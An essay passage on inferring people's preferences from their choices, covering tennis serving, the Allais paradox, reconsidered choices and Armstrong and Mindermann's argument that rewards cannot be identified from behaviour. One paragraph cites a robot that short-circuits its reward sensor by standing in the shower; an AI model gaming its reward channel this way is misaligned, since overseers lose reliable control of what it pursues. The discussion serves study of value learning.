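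The same reasoning can show that two people have the same tastes even when they choose differently. In Köszegi and Rabin's example, Giles and Fiona both value money by its square root, but only Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy. Each chooses between a bet that pays $9 on heads and $11 on tails and one that pays $11 on heads and $9.10 on tails. Giles takes the second, which pays more on average. After six heads in a row, Fiona takes the first because she thinks tails is more likely. An observer who assumes that Fiona knows the odds will think her preferences are erratic, but one who has measured her beliefs will find that she has the same utility function as Giles.

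Mistakes like this can be expensive. Köszegi and Rabin cite research by Terrance Odean and Brad Barber showing that small investors lose a lot of money in fees by trading too often. The investors may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly expect the shares they buy to do better than the ones they sell. If they also bet that the new shares would outperform the old ones, that would be strong evidence of the mistaken belief. An adviser should warn investors who hold that belief and leave alone those who trade because they enjoy it.

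Bets stop being a reliable guide to beliefs when the person already has a stake in the outcome, as Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge. An investor who will be poorer if the market falls may value an extra dollar more in that case. If it is worth twice as much to them, and they think a fall has a probability of one third, their best choice is to name a cutoff of one half. The same problem arose in the paralysed husband's case, and it limits the method where beliefs tend to matter most. An observer can safely assume that a person has no stake in a coin flip, but not in their own health, job or savings. In those cases the observer needs a proxy or has to ask.

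### Tennis players who want to win

An observer who already knows what an agent wants can instead infer what it believes from its choices. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that servers get a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, and asked what the servers must have believed to aim each serve where they did.

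The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. His best choice depends on how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. Anderson and colleagues estimated these probabilities in two ways for ten pairings of top men, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, using between 1,050 and 2,372 serves per pairing. They first estimated them from the outcomes of the serves. They then assumed that the server was choosing well given his own beliefs, and found the probabilities that would make his choices reasonable.

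The two estimates often disagreed. If the servers were looking ahead to the end of the game, their beliefs must have been too pessimistic. For example, Andy Murray won 72 percent of his service games against Djokovic, but the beliefs that best explain his serves imply that he would win only 58 percent. The researchers also calculated where each server should have aimed, given how his serves turned out. They estimated that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to about 92 percent. Such large gains are possible because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 55 percent of points, rather than 50, wins 62 percent of games. The gains would shrink once the receiver noticed and adapted.

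These inferred beliefs depend on the assumed choice rule. Anderson and colleagues compared servers who plan for the whole game with servers who think only about the current point, or only about the current serve. Planning for the whole game fit best for only one of the ten pairings, thinking about the point for four, and thinking about the serve for three. A purely statistical description fit best for the other two. Under the short-sighted rules, the inferred beliefs imply chances of winning much closer to the real ones, and Murray's implied chance is about 72 percent. Even so, the researchers attribute the poor serving mainly to wrong beliefs rather than to an inability to plan, because a server with accurate beliefs who thought only about the current point would do nearly as well as a perfect planner.

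Other researchers have found much less wrong with how professionals serve. If players serve as well as they can against a well-prepared opponent, they should win equally often in every direction, since otherwise they could gain by using the better direction more. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) studied nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference between these findings and their own largely to what they call muscle memory, which makes the result of a serve depend on where the last few went. They rejected equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings when they allowed for muscle memory, but in only two when they left it out.

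A player may also know things that the records leave out. One reviewer objected that a server could be acting on knowledge of his own health or stamina, in which case his beliefs might be right and the researchers' estimates wrong for that day. Anderson and colleagues answer that their recommended serves would still win more often on average, even though they are based on less information than the player has. This is good evidence that the players could serve better, but weaker evidence about what any of them believed on a given day.

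Rawat and Rust point out that the study can identify beliefs only because the reward can reasonably be treated as known and because the researchers restricted the form the beliefs could take. Assuming that a tennis player wants to win is safer than most assumptions about reward. But a server who also enjoys hitting a spectacular ace, or who wants to spare a sore shoulder for the next set, will sometimes aim where he is less likely to win the game. The observer will then mistake a preference for a false belief. The reverse can happen with the fruit bowl, where the observer may mistake a fear that the apples are wax for a dislike of apples.

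## Decide which choices count: first, reconsidered or mistaken

Even if an observer knows which fruits a person noticed and what they believed about each, the observer still has to decide how much each pick reveals about what the person wants. Someone reading their phone in the canteen queue may take whichever fruit is under their hand. Giving that pick the same weight as the others assumes it is equally good evidence of what they want.

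Suppose the person in the hundred lunches picked without thinking on 20 of the days, and was equally likely to take either fruit on those days. Those picks would account for about 10 apples and 10 bananas. The other 80 would be about 60 apples and 20 bananas, which gives the apple a utility of ln(60/20) ≈ 1.10 instead of 0.85. But thoughtless picks need not be random. If the person took an apple out of habit on all 20 days, their considered picks were 50 apples and 30 bananas, and the apple's utility is only ln(50/30) ≈ 0.51.

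The record of 70 and 30 fits both accounts. The canteen manager can ignore the difference, since distracted people still eat fruit. The sister would do better to use the considered picks, if she can identify them. Websites that learn from clicks have the same problem, because a feed built on fast choices will keep offering what people pick in a hurry. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, compares Facebook to a breakfast buffet where people take a donut when they choose fast and a banana when they choose slowly.

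To find out which choices people would stand by, researchers can show them what they chose and invite them to think again. The answer people then give is their reconsidered choice. Most such studies use gambles, because expected utility theory makes it clear when two choices between gambles conflict.

### Savage's second thoughts

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers violated Savage's own theory. Savage's 1954 book includes a version of these choices with the prizes below. The player draws one of 100 tickets.

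| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

The player chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Many people, including Savage, choose A because it makes them rich for certain, and then D because it offers five times the prize for almost the same chance of winning.

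No expected-utility function fits those answers. Write n, u and v for the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2.5 million. Choosing A over B means that u > 0.01n + 0.10v + 0.89u, and choosing D over C means that 0.90n + 0.10v > 0.11u + 0.89n. These simplify to

$$0.11u > 0.01n + 0.10v \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01n + 0.10v > 0.11u$$

which contradict each other.

In the last column of the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without that column, C is identical to A, and D to B. Choosing A and D therefore conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that a part two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. The independence axiom applies the same idea to gambles with known probabilities. After setting the tickets out like this, Savage kept A but switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though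 he granted that in one sense preferences are subjective and cannot be wrong.

The principle required Savage to change one of his two answers but didn't determine which. If we set n to 0 and u to 1, his revised answers imply that $2.5 million has a utility below 1.1. Someone who kept D and switched from A to B would also have satisfied the principle, but their answers would imply a utility above 1.1. An observer who wants to resolve such a conflict for someone else therefore has to ask which answer that person would give up.

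Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and did not need correcting. An observer can make them consistent by describing the options more finely, as with the last apple in the basket. Drawing ticket 1 under B means getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $500,000, which may feel much worse than losing under D. Suppose that outcome has a utility of −5, while winning nothing under C or D has a utility of 0, $500,000 has 1, and $2.5 million has 1.5. Then A beats B by 1 to 0.99, and D beats C by 0.15 to 0.11. Whether choosing A and D is a mistake depends on whether the player, on reflection, would still give that outcome a utility of −5.

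### Let people hear the arguments

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) had business executives make some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and discuss the principles with him for about half an hour. They could then revise their choices. Most of their choices fitted the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally nudged the executives towards his own view.

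In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. In their first experiment, 29 people faced an Allais problem, read an argument against the position they had taken, and chose again. Breaking the sure-thing principle remained the most common response. In a second experiment, people read both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle more convincing, yet most of them then followed the principle in the Allais problem.

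Twenty-nine people making imaginary choices is weak evidence, but the main result held when 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück took the same kind of test for real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle, and 32 of those obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it at first, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument. So 61 people broke the principle in the second round, 50 of them in the way Allais had defended. In the first round, the violations were split fairly evenly between the two possible directions.

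In total, 65 of the 147 people switched answers. Each had read only the argument against their own first answer. An observer who showed everyone only Savage's argument would have found that reflection favoured Savage, and showing everyone only Allais's would probably have produced the opposite result. An observer who counts reconsidered choices must therefore also decide what people are shown before they reconsider.

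### Show people two of their own answers

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, wanted people to notice conflicts between their own choices without anyone arguing for either option. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. For instance, one screen showed two 50 percent chances in a row, while another showed the equivalent 25 percent chance. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, about 26 percent had at first chosen differently on two such screens.

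The computer then showed pairs of answers side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could keep both answers, change either one, or reverse both. About half the pairs already agreed, which let the researchers check whether people change their answers just because they are asked. The returning students brought 46 percent of the conflicting pairs into agreement, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already agreed.

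By the end of the second session, conflicts between screens had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the number possible, and cycles like the hiring committee's had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. One kind of conflict stayed at about 14 percent. In these conflicts, students chose differently late in a plan depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. For these students, as for Maurice and his holidays, the observer's description of an option may need to include what they gave up.

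Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student has a certain aversion to risk and also makes random errors. Over the two sessions, the variance of the errors fell by roughly 70 percent, but average risk aversion showed no clear change. This suggests that reconsidering mainly reduced random errors rather than shifting the estimate of average risk aversion. However, the students were unusually willing to take risks from the start, and older savers might change more.

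The researchers looked for a version of the questions whose first answers would predict what students settled on later, and found none. Students did not even tend to revise towards the answers they had given on the simpler screens. This suggests that the procedure can't be shortened by asking only the clearest version of each question.

### People who break their own rules

In the main experiment of *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw six standard rules, drawn with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. They could endorse each rule by letting it determine a choice for them, or make that choice themselves. They then chose between actual gambles, and finally saw every case in which they had broken a rule they had endorsed.

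One of the rules was the consistency condition from the example of the three drinks. A participant might endorse this rule and choose a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. They would then break the rule if they chose the 40 percent chance of $6 when the $7 gamble was no longer available. The screen showed the rule next to both choices, and the participant could drop the rule, change either choice, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might determine what they were paid.

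About 85 percent of participants endorsed each rule, but those who endorsed a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for participants who had not endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw that their gambles conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the gambles to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

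Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. To check that participants were not just agreeing with anything put in front of them, they had also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of independence implies that someone who prefers coffee to tea should prefer an even chance of tea to an even chance of coffee. Only about one participant in ten endorsed any given opposite rule. But those who did, and then broke it, sometimes changed their gambles to fit it. In a follow-up with 500 people online, they did so as often as people who had endorsed independence itself:

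| Rule endorsed and then broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the gambles to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Its opposite, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their gambles without removing the conflict.)

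About a quarter of the online participants endorsed the opposite rule, and they tended to do badly on questions testing whether they had understood the task. Even so, it is hard to treat 31 percent as evidence that people recognised an error in one row and as meaningless in the other. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit independence as to drop it (36 against 17 percent), while above-average scorers did each about equally often. If revision were mainly a matter of insight, we would expect the better reasoners to favour the rule more strongly.

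### Corrected, embarrassed or changed

People may revise a choice because they notice a mistake, because they do not want to look inconsistent, or because thinking about the choice has changed their preferences. The Cornell students reported all three reasons, though they rarely admitted to the second. After revising, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake, 38 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, and only 1 percent of the time that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted.

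Those answers probably understate the pressure. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and Benjamin and colleagues later recommended "and" instead. Each option had the same letters on both screens, which hinted that the answers ought to match. We can't rule this pressure out from the pairs that already agreed, because matching answers give students no reason to feel embarrassed.

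Benjamin and colleagues may be right that the 38 percent had come to understand their preferences better. But if these students' preferences had changed, their revised choices are no guide to what produced the first ones. An adviser might still use the revised choices, but a psychologist explaining the original behaviour should not. Lessons about choice can also have side effects. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* describes an attempt to teach people not to avoid bets merely because the odds are unknown. After the most effective lessons, people still chose the better-paying bet only 82 to 85 percent of the time. They had also become slightly more willing to take risks with known odds, which the lessons were not about.

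Repeating the whole procedure some weeks later is a harder test of whether students were uncovering a ranking they already had. If they were, their reconsidered choices in the two sessions should match. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, first answers matched in 72.5 percent of cases and reconsidered ones in 77.7 percent. Disagreement between sessions fell by about a fifth, while conflicts between screens fell by nearly two-thirds. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from students who liked two plans almost equally, but much of the consistency gained in one session seems not to have carried over to the other.

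An observer can guard against pressure by mixing in consistent pairs and bad rules, wording the question neutrally, and sometimes letting people return to their first answer. Asking for reasons before the choice puts less pressure on people because it doesn't point out any conflict. It removed the difference between the "saved" and "die" wordings in one experiment and only reduced it in others. But explaining themselves also makes people worse at some kinds of judgement, such as those that depend on feelings.

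Tiredness, by contrast, makes people leave errors in place. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. An unrevised choice is therefore weak evidence that someone stands by it, especially at the end of a long session.

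### Three ways to count

The simplest policy is to count every choice and treat conflicts between choices as noise in the choice rule. This suits an observer who wants to predict choices that people will make in the same unreflective way. It works less well when the errors lean in one direction, because noise that favours neither option cannot account for them.

The second policy is to count only reconsidered choices. This gives the observer a consistent ranking more often, but people may have changed their choices because they felt pressure to or because their preferences had changed. It also means telling people that they did not want what they first chose. Kirby Nielsen told Caltech, where she works, that it "sounds crazy" to tell a shopper who picked apples that they really prefer oranges.

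Bernheim and Rangel proposed a third policy in 2009, which avoids choosing between first and second thoughts. It keeps a ranking only if no situation reverses it. Write C(M, d) for the set of options the agent is willing to choose from menu M in circumstances d, such as a particular wording, position or time of day. Then x ranks above y, written x P* y, if the agent never chooses y when x is also available:

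$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(M,d)\ \text{ for every } (M,d) \text{ with } x, y \in M$$

In the hundred lunches, the person took each fruit while the other was available, so the relation ranks neither above the other. If pears had also been on the counter every day and the person had never taken one, both apples and bananas would rank above pears. The sister would then know not to pack a pear, but not whether to pack an apple or a banana.

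That caution is appropriate if the person takes apples in the morning and bananas in the afternoon, and nobody can say which time of day shows their real taste. But it is excessive if they chose an apple 99 times and a banana once by accident, because the accident alone removes the ranking. The relation also doesn't resolve Allais's paradox. People usually choose A over B and D over C, and because they have reversed neither choice, the relation keeps both rankings even though no expected-utility function fits them both.

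Savage changed his mind about C and D, so the three policies treat his answers differently:

| What the observer counts | A or B | C or D | Utility of $2.5 million, with nothing at 0 and $500,000 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice | A | D at first, then C | No figure fits all three choices |
| Reconsidered choices | A | C | Below 1.1 |
| Rankings that no situation reverses | A | No ranking | Below 1.1, if he maximises expected utility |

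Observers can combine the policies. Bernheim and Rangel allow them to exclude situations where other evidence shows that the agent misunderstood the options, and apply the relation to the rest. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues similarly that, when regulating, officials should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives, but only when those choices are well informed and sufficiently free of bias. Someone then has to decide how well informed and how free of bias a choice must be.

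### Is there a consistent agent underneath?

Calling a choice a mistake suggests that the person was trying to choose something else. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists who correct people's choices assume this without showing it. In their view, these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with a complete and consistent ranking of the options that errors keep from showing in the person's choices, but nobody has explained what kind of thinking would produce such a ranking without the errors.

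A person may not have a preference between fruits that is independent of how they are displayed. For example, someone in a canteen might like whichever fruit is at the front because it looks more appetising there. With perfect information, unlimited time and faultless logic, they would still find the front fruit more appetising. They have made no error that an observer could correct to find out whether they "really" prefer apples, so an observer who reports a ranking that ignores position has invented it.

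Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can usefully attribute a settled preference to someone without believing that an inner agent exists. He treats the attribution as an account of what matters most to the actual person, who can accept or dispute it. He added that such accounts are of little use unless observers can learn about them from behaviour, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to do so.

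Köszegi and Rabin add that the observer can sometimes detect a mistake without asking anyone to reflect. Suppose a woman bets on what she will order at a future meal. She bets on a main course when she is hungry and on a starter when she is full, but her order depends only on how hungry she is at the meal. If she wants to win the bets, she is wrong about her future choices. The observer can then give more weight to what she orders at the meal than to what she would have ordered in advance. This assumes that she makes no mistake when she orders at the meal.

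These replies answer the objection when a person has a false belief or will disown the choice on seeing it. They do not show that everyone already has a full ranking, and the experiments suggest that many people don't. Nearly all the Cornell students ended up without cycles, which supports assuming a ranking for them within a session. In Osnabrück, two groups that heard opposite arguments moved in opposite directions. When second thoughts depend that much on the prompt, the observer should report a range of utilities or no ranking.

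### Preferences that pass reflection and then change

In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI advisers should aim for "reflective equilibrium". They take the term from the philosopher John Rawls and use it to mean what a person would choose if they applied their most considered judgement to all the information available at the time. The person needn't do the thinking themselves, so an algorithm could do much of it.

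They write D(X) for the person's actual decision in circumstances X, D*(X) for the considered one, and define the error as

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^{*}(X)$$

Taking choices at face value assumes that people make little or no error. Enrolling everyone in a pension plan by default assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, by saving too little. Ordinary recommender systems assume that errors average out among similar people in similar situations. Ludwig and colleagues want methods that allow errors to differ from person to person. They point to a savings scheme in which workers first talked to an adviser. Afterwards, 28 percent raised their contributions immediately, 56 percent chose to start increases at their next pay rise, and 16 percent chose no increase.

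No one can observe D*, but one proposed test is for an adviser to give a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions, and see whether they change their decisions. People who have reached equilibrium should change their decisions less. Stubborn people and people who ignored the messages would also pass this test, so the adviser would need to check that users had taken in what they were told.

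The standard deliberately excludes hindsight, so a person's decision can still have been the considered one even if experience later changes their preferences. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, criticises this exclusion. People may endorse a choice after careful thought and regret it decades later, and he asks which judgement should count as their welfare. He imagines a seventy-year-old whose choices passed every test of reflection but did not survive "time and experience".

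Nagaraj also tried the proposal on two simulated car buyers run by an AI model. He built one to be drawn to a luxury car against its considered values. General advice in favour of practical cars did not correct its choice, but reminding it, after it had chosen the luxury car, to consult its own values did. He calls this a finger exercise, and it works partly because he wrote the considered values in himself. Infante and his co-authors question whether human buyers have such values to consult.

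Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when they were younger. By their own definition of a mistake, the survey can't settle whether these people made one. They may be recognising an error, or they may now want money that their younger selves would still have spent after careful thought. A sister packing someone's lunch for tomorrow can usually ignore this difference, because that person will want much the same thing tomorrow as today, but a pension adviser has to decide how much weight to give the wishes of a client's older self, who can't be asked yet.

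## Choose a rule that links utility to action

Suppose the person at the hundred lunches noticed both fruits every day, knew what each would be like, and on reflection stands by all 70 apples and all 30 bananas. The observer still has to assume how well the person pursues what they want, and different choice rules turn the same record into different utilities:

| Assumed choice rule | Apple's utility, with the banana's at 0 |
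|---|---|
| Always takes the better fruit | 0, because only a tie allows both choices |
| Takes the better fruit on 40 days and picks at random on 60 | Above 0, by an unknown amount |
| Logit choice | 0.85 |
| Logit choice that leans towards the worse fruit | −0.85 |
| Takes apples 70 percent of the time whatever they want | Any number |

For the fourth row, the observer puts a minus sign in front of each utility in the logit formula. Then 0.7 = e^(−u) / (e^(−u) + 1), so u = −ln(70/30) ≈ −0.85. Observing more lunches would not show whether u is 0.85 or −0.85.

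Rubinstein and Salant describe a perfectly reliable version of this backwards chooser, a person who always picks whatever gives the least happiness. This person's choices pass every consistency test. Few people would consider the case realistic, but an observer who rules it out does so by assumption, as does one who rules out more ordinary mistakes.

### Every reward function fits every policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is. It describes an agent by a planner-reward pair. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a choice rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all of the agent's biases and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

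An observer with complete knowledge of the policy, which no real observer has, could predict what the agent would do in every situation and would learn nothing more by watching. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One example is the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So even complete knowledge of the policy rules out no reward function.

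Suppose a woman drinks coffee at eight in the morning, tea at three, and coffee again at eleven at night, after which she lies awake. At least five pairs fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To be alert by day and asleep at night | Well by day, but at night she forgets how long coffee lasts | Offer decaf at eleven |
| To be drowsy by day and awake at night | Badly by day, but by luck she gets it right at night | Take away the morning coffee |
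| Nothing | She drinks these drinks whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To drink exactly what she drinks | Perfectly | Serve the same drinks |
| To drink anything else | She always does the opposite | Serve different drinks |

The second pair is the first with both parts reversed. The last three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and they exist for every policy:

$$(p_\pi,\ 0) \qquad\qquad (p_g,\ R_\pi) \qquad\qquad (-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$$

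Here p_π is the indifferent planner, which produces the agent's policy π from any reward function, and 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. R_π gives 1 to the action the agent takes in each state and 0 to every other action, so p_g reproduces the agent's behavior under R_π. The opposite planner, −p_g, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it reproduces the same behavior under −R_π.

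If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, watching it in more environments may never be enough to infer its rewards. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what the agent should do, and watching a perfect optimiser in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity.

### Half of the worst possible loss

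For someone who will act on the estimate, the natural measure of harm is regret, meaning how much less reward a policy collects than the best policy would. With V for the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R, and V* for the best total possible,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^{*}_{R} - V^{\pi}_{R}$$

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret for robots that cannot trust their reward signal. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reads maximum reward. The robot has no way to tell whether the shower reading is false or the reading it gets for baking cakes is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to observers of people, since the behaviour of someone whose rationality is unknown is also a signal that may be corrupted in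 any way. Whatever policy the helper follows,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. It uses the reward function R for which the best policy's total reward, M, and the worst policy's, m, differ most. A helper whose policy earns V under R has a regret of M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the helper earns −V, and the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret any policy can have, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

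For example, suppose the sister packs an apple or a banana in each of 100 lunches, and one fruit is worth 1 more than the other, but she doesn't know which. Packing k apples loses her 100 − k if apples are better and k if bananas are. The larger of these losses is always at least 50. Alternating the fruits makes both exactly 50, so no plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

This is a worst case, and how likely it is remains open. Someone who gives the mirror-image reward function a one-in-a-million chance of being correct can sensibly ignore it, but they can't have got that probability from the record of choices.

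### Why preferring simpler pairs does not help

Scientists who face many theories that fit their data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They make three claims about what happens when an observer prefers shorter pairs:

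| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The three degenerate pairs are close to the shortest compatible pair | Proved, if the programming language can express six basic operations briefly |
| Any pair and its reverse are about equally long | Proved under the same condition |
| The pair that people would find reasonable is not close to the shortest | Argued, and stated as a conjecture |

The proof of the claim about degenerate pairs starts with the shortest compatible pair, whose planner produces the policy when run on its reward function. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores its reward and outputs the policy, together with a reward of zero. The degenerate pair is therefore at most those few lines longer than the shortest pair. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs.

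The condition on the language matters because a pair's length depends on the language describing it, and a rigged language could use the single symbol "0" for the reasonable pair. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that steps such as negating a function, or finding the action with the highest reward, add little length, and how little is a matter of intuition.

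The conjecture is harder to make precise, because "reasonable" here means agreeing with human judgements of rationality, which nobody can write out in full. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that thinkers have spent centuries looking for a simple way to separate people's aims from their errors without finding one, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

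Occam's razor still fails if it penalises slow programs as well as long ones. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, and the other two degenerate pairs can be made nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code. In a note on Armstrong's earlier blog version of the argument, an editor cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and may not carry over to the other complexity penalties used in machine learning, though the editor thinks those would probably fail too.

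### Laws and initial conditions

Critics reply that Occam's razor may be enough. Suppose the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to write down their real wants and their real way of pursuing them. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so its shortest program would contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra lines. A search that tried programs in order of length would then find the reasonable pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't rule this out. Even if the reasonable pair is very complicated, there may be no simpler way to generate the same behaviour.

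The critics also argue that the reasoning would undermine physics. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions to generate the history of the universe. That history also has degenerate explanations, such as initial conditions that list every event and a law that reads out the list. If these count as nearly as simple as the real laws, scientists can't use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics either, yet most of them trust it for that purpose.

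Armstrong answers that physicists mainly want to predict, and predicting a person requires only their policy. Splitting that policy into wants and errors is a further step that predictions can't test. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he compares general relativity with a theory on which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, but two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different results when an AI system acts on them. A commenter on that post gives the examples of an account on which someone who drinks coffee would rather not, and another on which someone who avoids heroin wants it and avoids it by mistake.

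Armstrong also argues that the reasonable pair must generate both the policy and all the facts about when the person errs, so it must be longer than the degenerate pairs unless a short program can derive those facts from the policy. The critics say this assumes what it needs to prove, since the dispute is about whether a short program can do that. They also point out that physicists want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which requires laws as well as a list of events.

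The critics are right that the conjecture is open, but the reversed pair is harder for them to dismiss. The usual way of weighting programs halves the weight for each extra bit of length, so if the two minus signs add ten bits to the reversed pair, it gets about a thousandth of the sensible pair's weight. However, sometimes the sensible pair needs the extra minus signs instead. For example, the shortest description of a driver who always takes the fastest route is "choose the route with the smallest travel time". Read as a planner-reward pair, with travel time as the reward, this describes someone who loves long journeys and always fails to get one.

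### Look inside the agent

Facts about how an agent reaches its decisions might separate its wants from its errors when its behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. The five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls in either case.

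Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see the difference. In one case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the observer knows which part of her brain stands for "my chance of winning". (Seeing how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand would help too, but the observer would still have to assume that she doesn't play backwards.)

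Beliefs and preferences are easier to separate in some artificial agents. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes designs in which the programmer writes the agent's model of the world and its estimates of value as separate data structures. The programmer can then locate each one in memory, even without being able to interpret its contents. Nobody has labelled a brain this way, but an observer could look for parts that behave as beliefs and preferences should, for example by requiring that new observations change beliefs faster than preferences. Each such requirement excludes some degenerate accounts, but the observer has to assume it rather than infer it from the data.

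Even full knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not reveal what it prefers. In Armstrong's blog version, an agent is programmed only to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and a second button after that. The switch may have forced the agent away from the button it likes, freed it to press the one it always liked, or changed what it likes. In a human, these would correspond to brain surgery under duress, release from a tiresome social obligation, and a change of taste.

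De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks for structure among a person's values instead. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. He argues that people value many things as means to others. If a vaccine cuts someone's chance of flu from 20 to 5 percent, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to them, the vaccine is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15. An observer who sees them get vaccinated can work back to the value they put on avoiding flu, which a bare list of utilities would not reveal.

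This lets an observer extend a few known values to many unknown ones, including the value of avoiding disasters that have never happened. But it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because if we change the sign of every value, the vaccine is worth −15 and avoiding flu −100, and the same calculation still connects them. De Font-Reaulx assumes at the start that people act to get what they want.

### The rules in use

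Perfect optimisation is the strictest choice rule because it assumes that agents intend everything they do. It implies that a friend who gets drunk and knocks over the furniture wanted to knock it over. The evidence partly supports the rule. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* reports on three large experiments in which many people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, but not with maximising expected utility. An observer who infers such people's utilities from gambles by assuming they weight each outcome's utility by its known probability is using the wrong rule, even though their choices are consistent.

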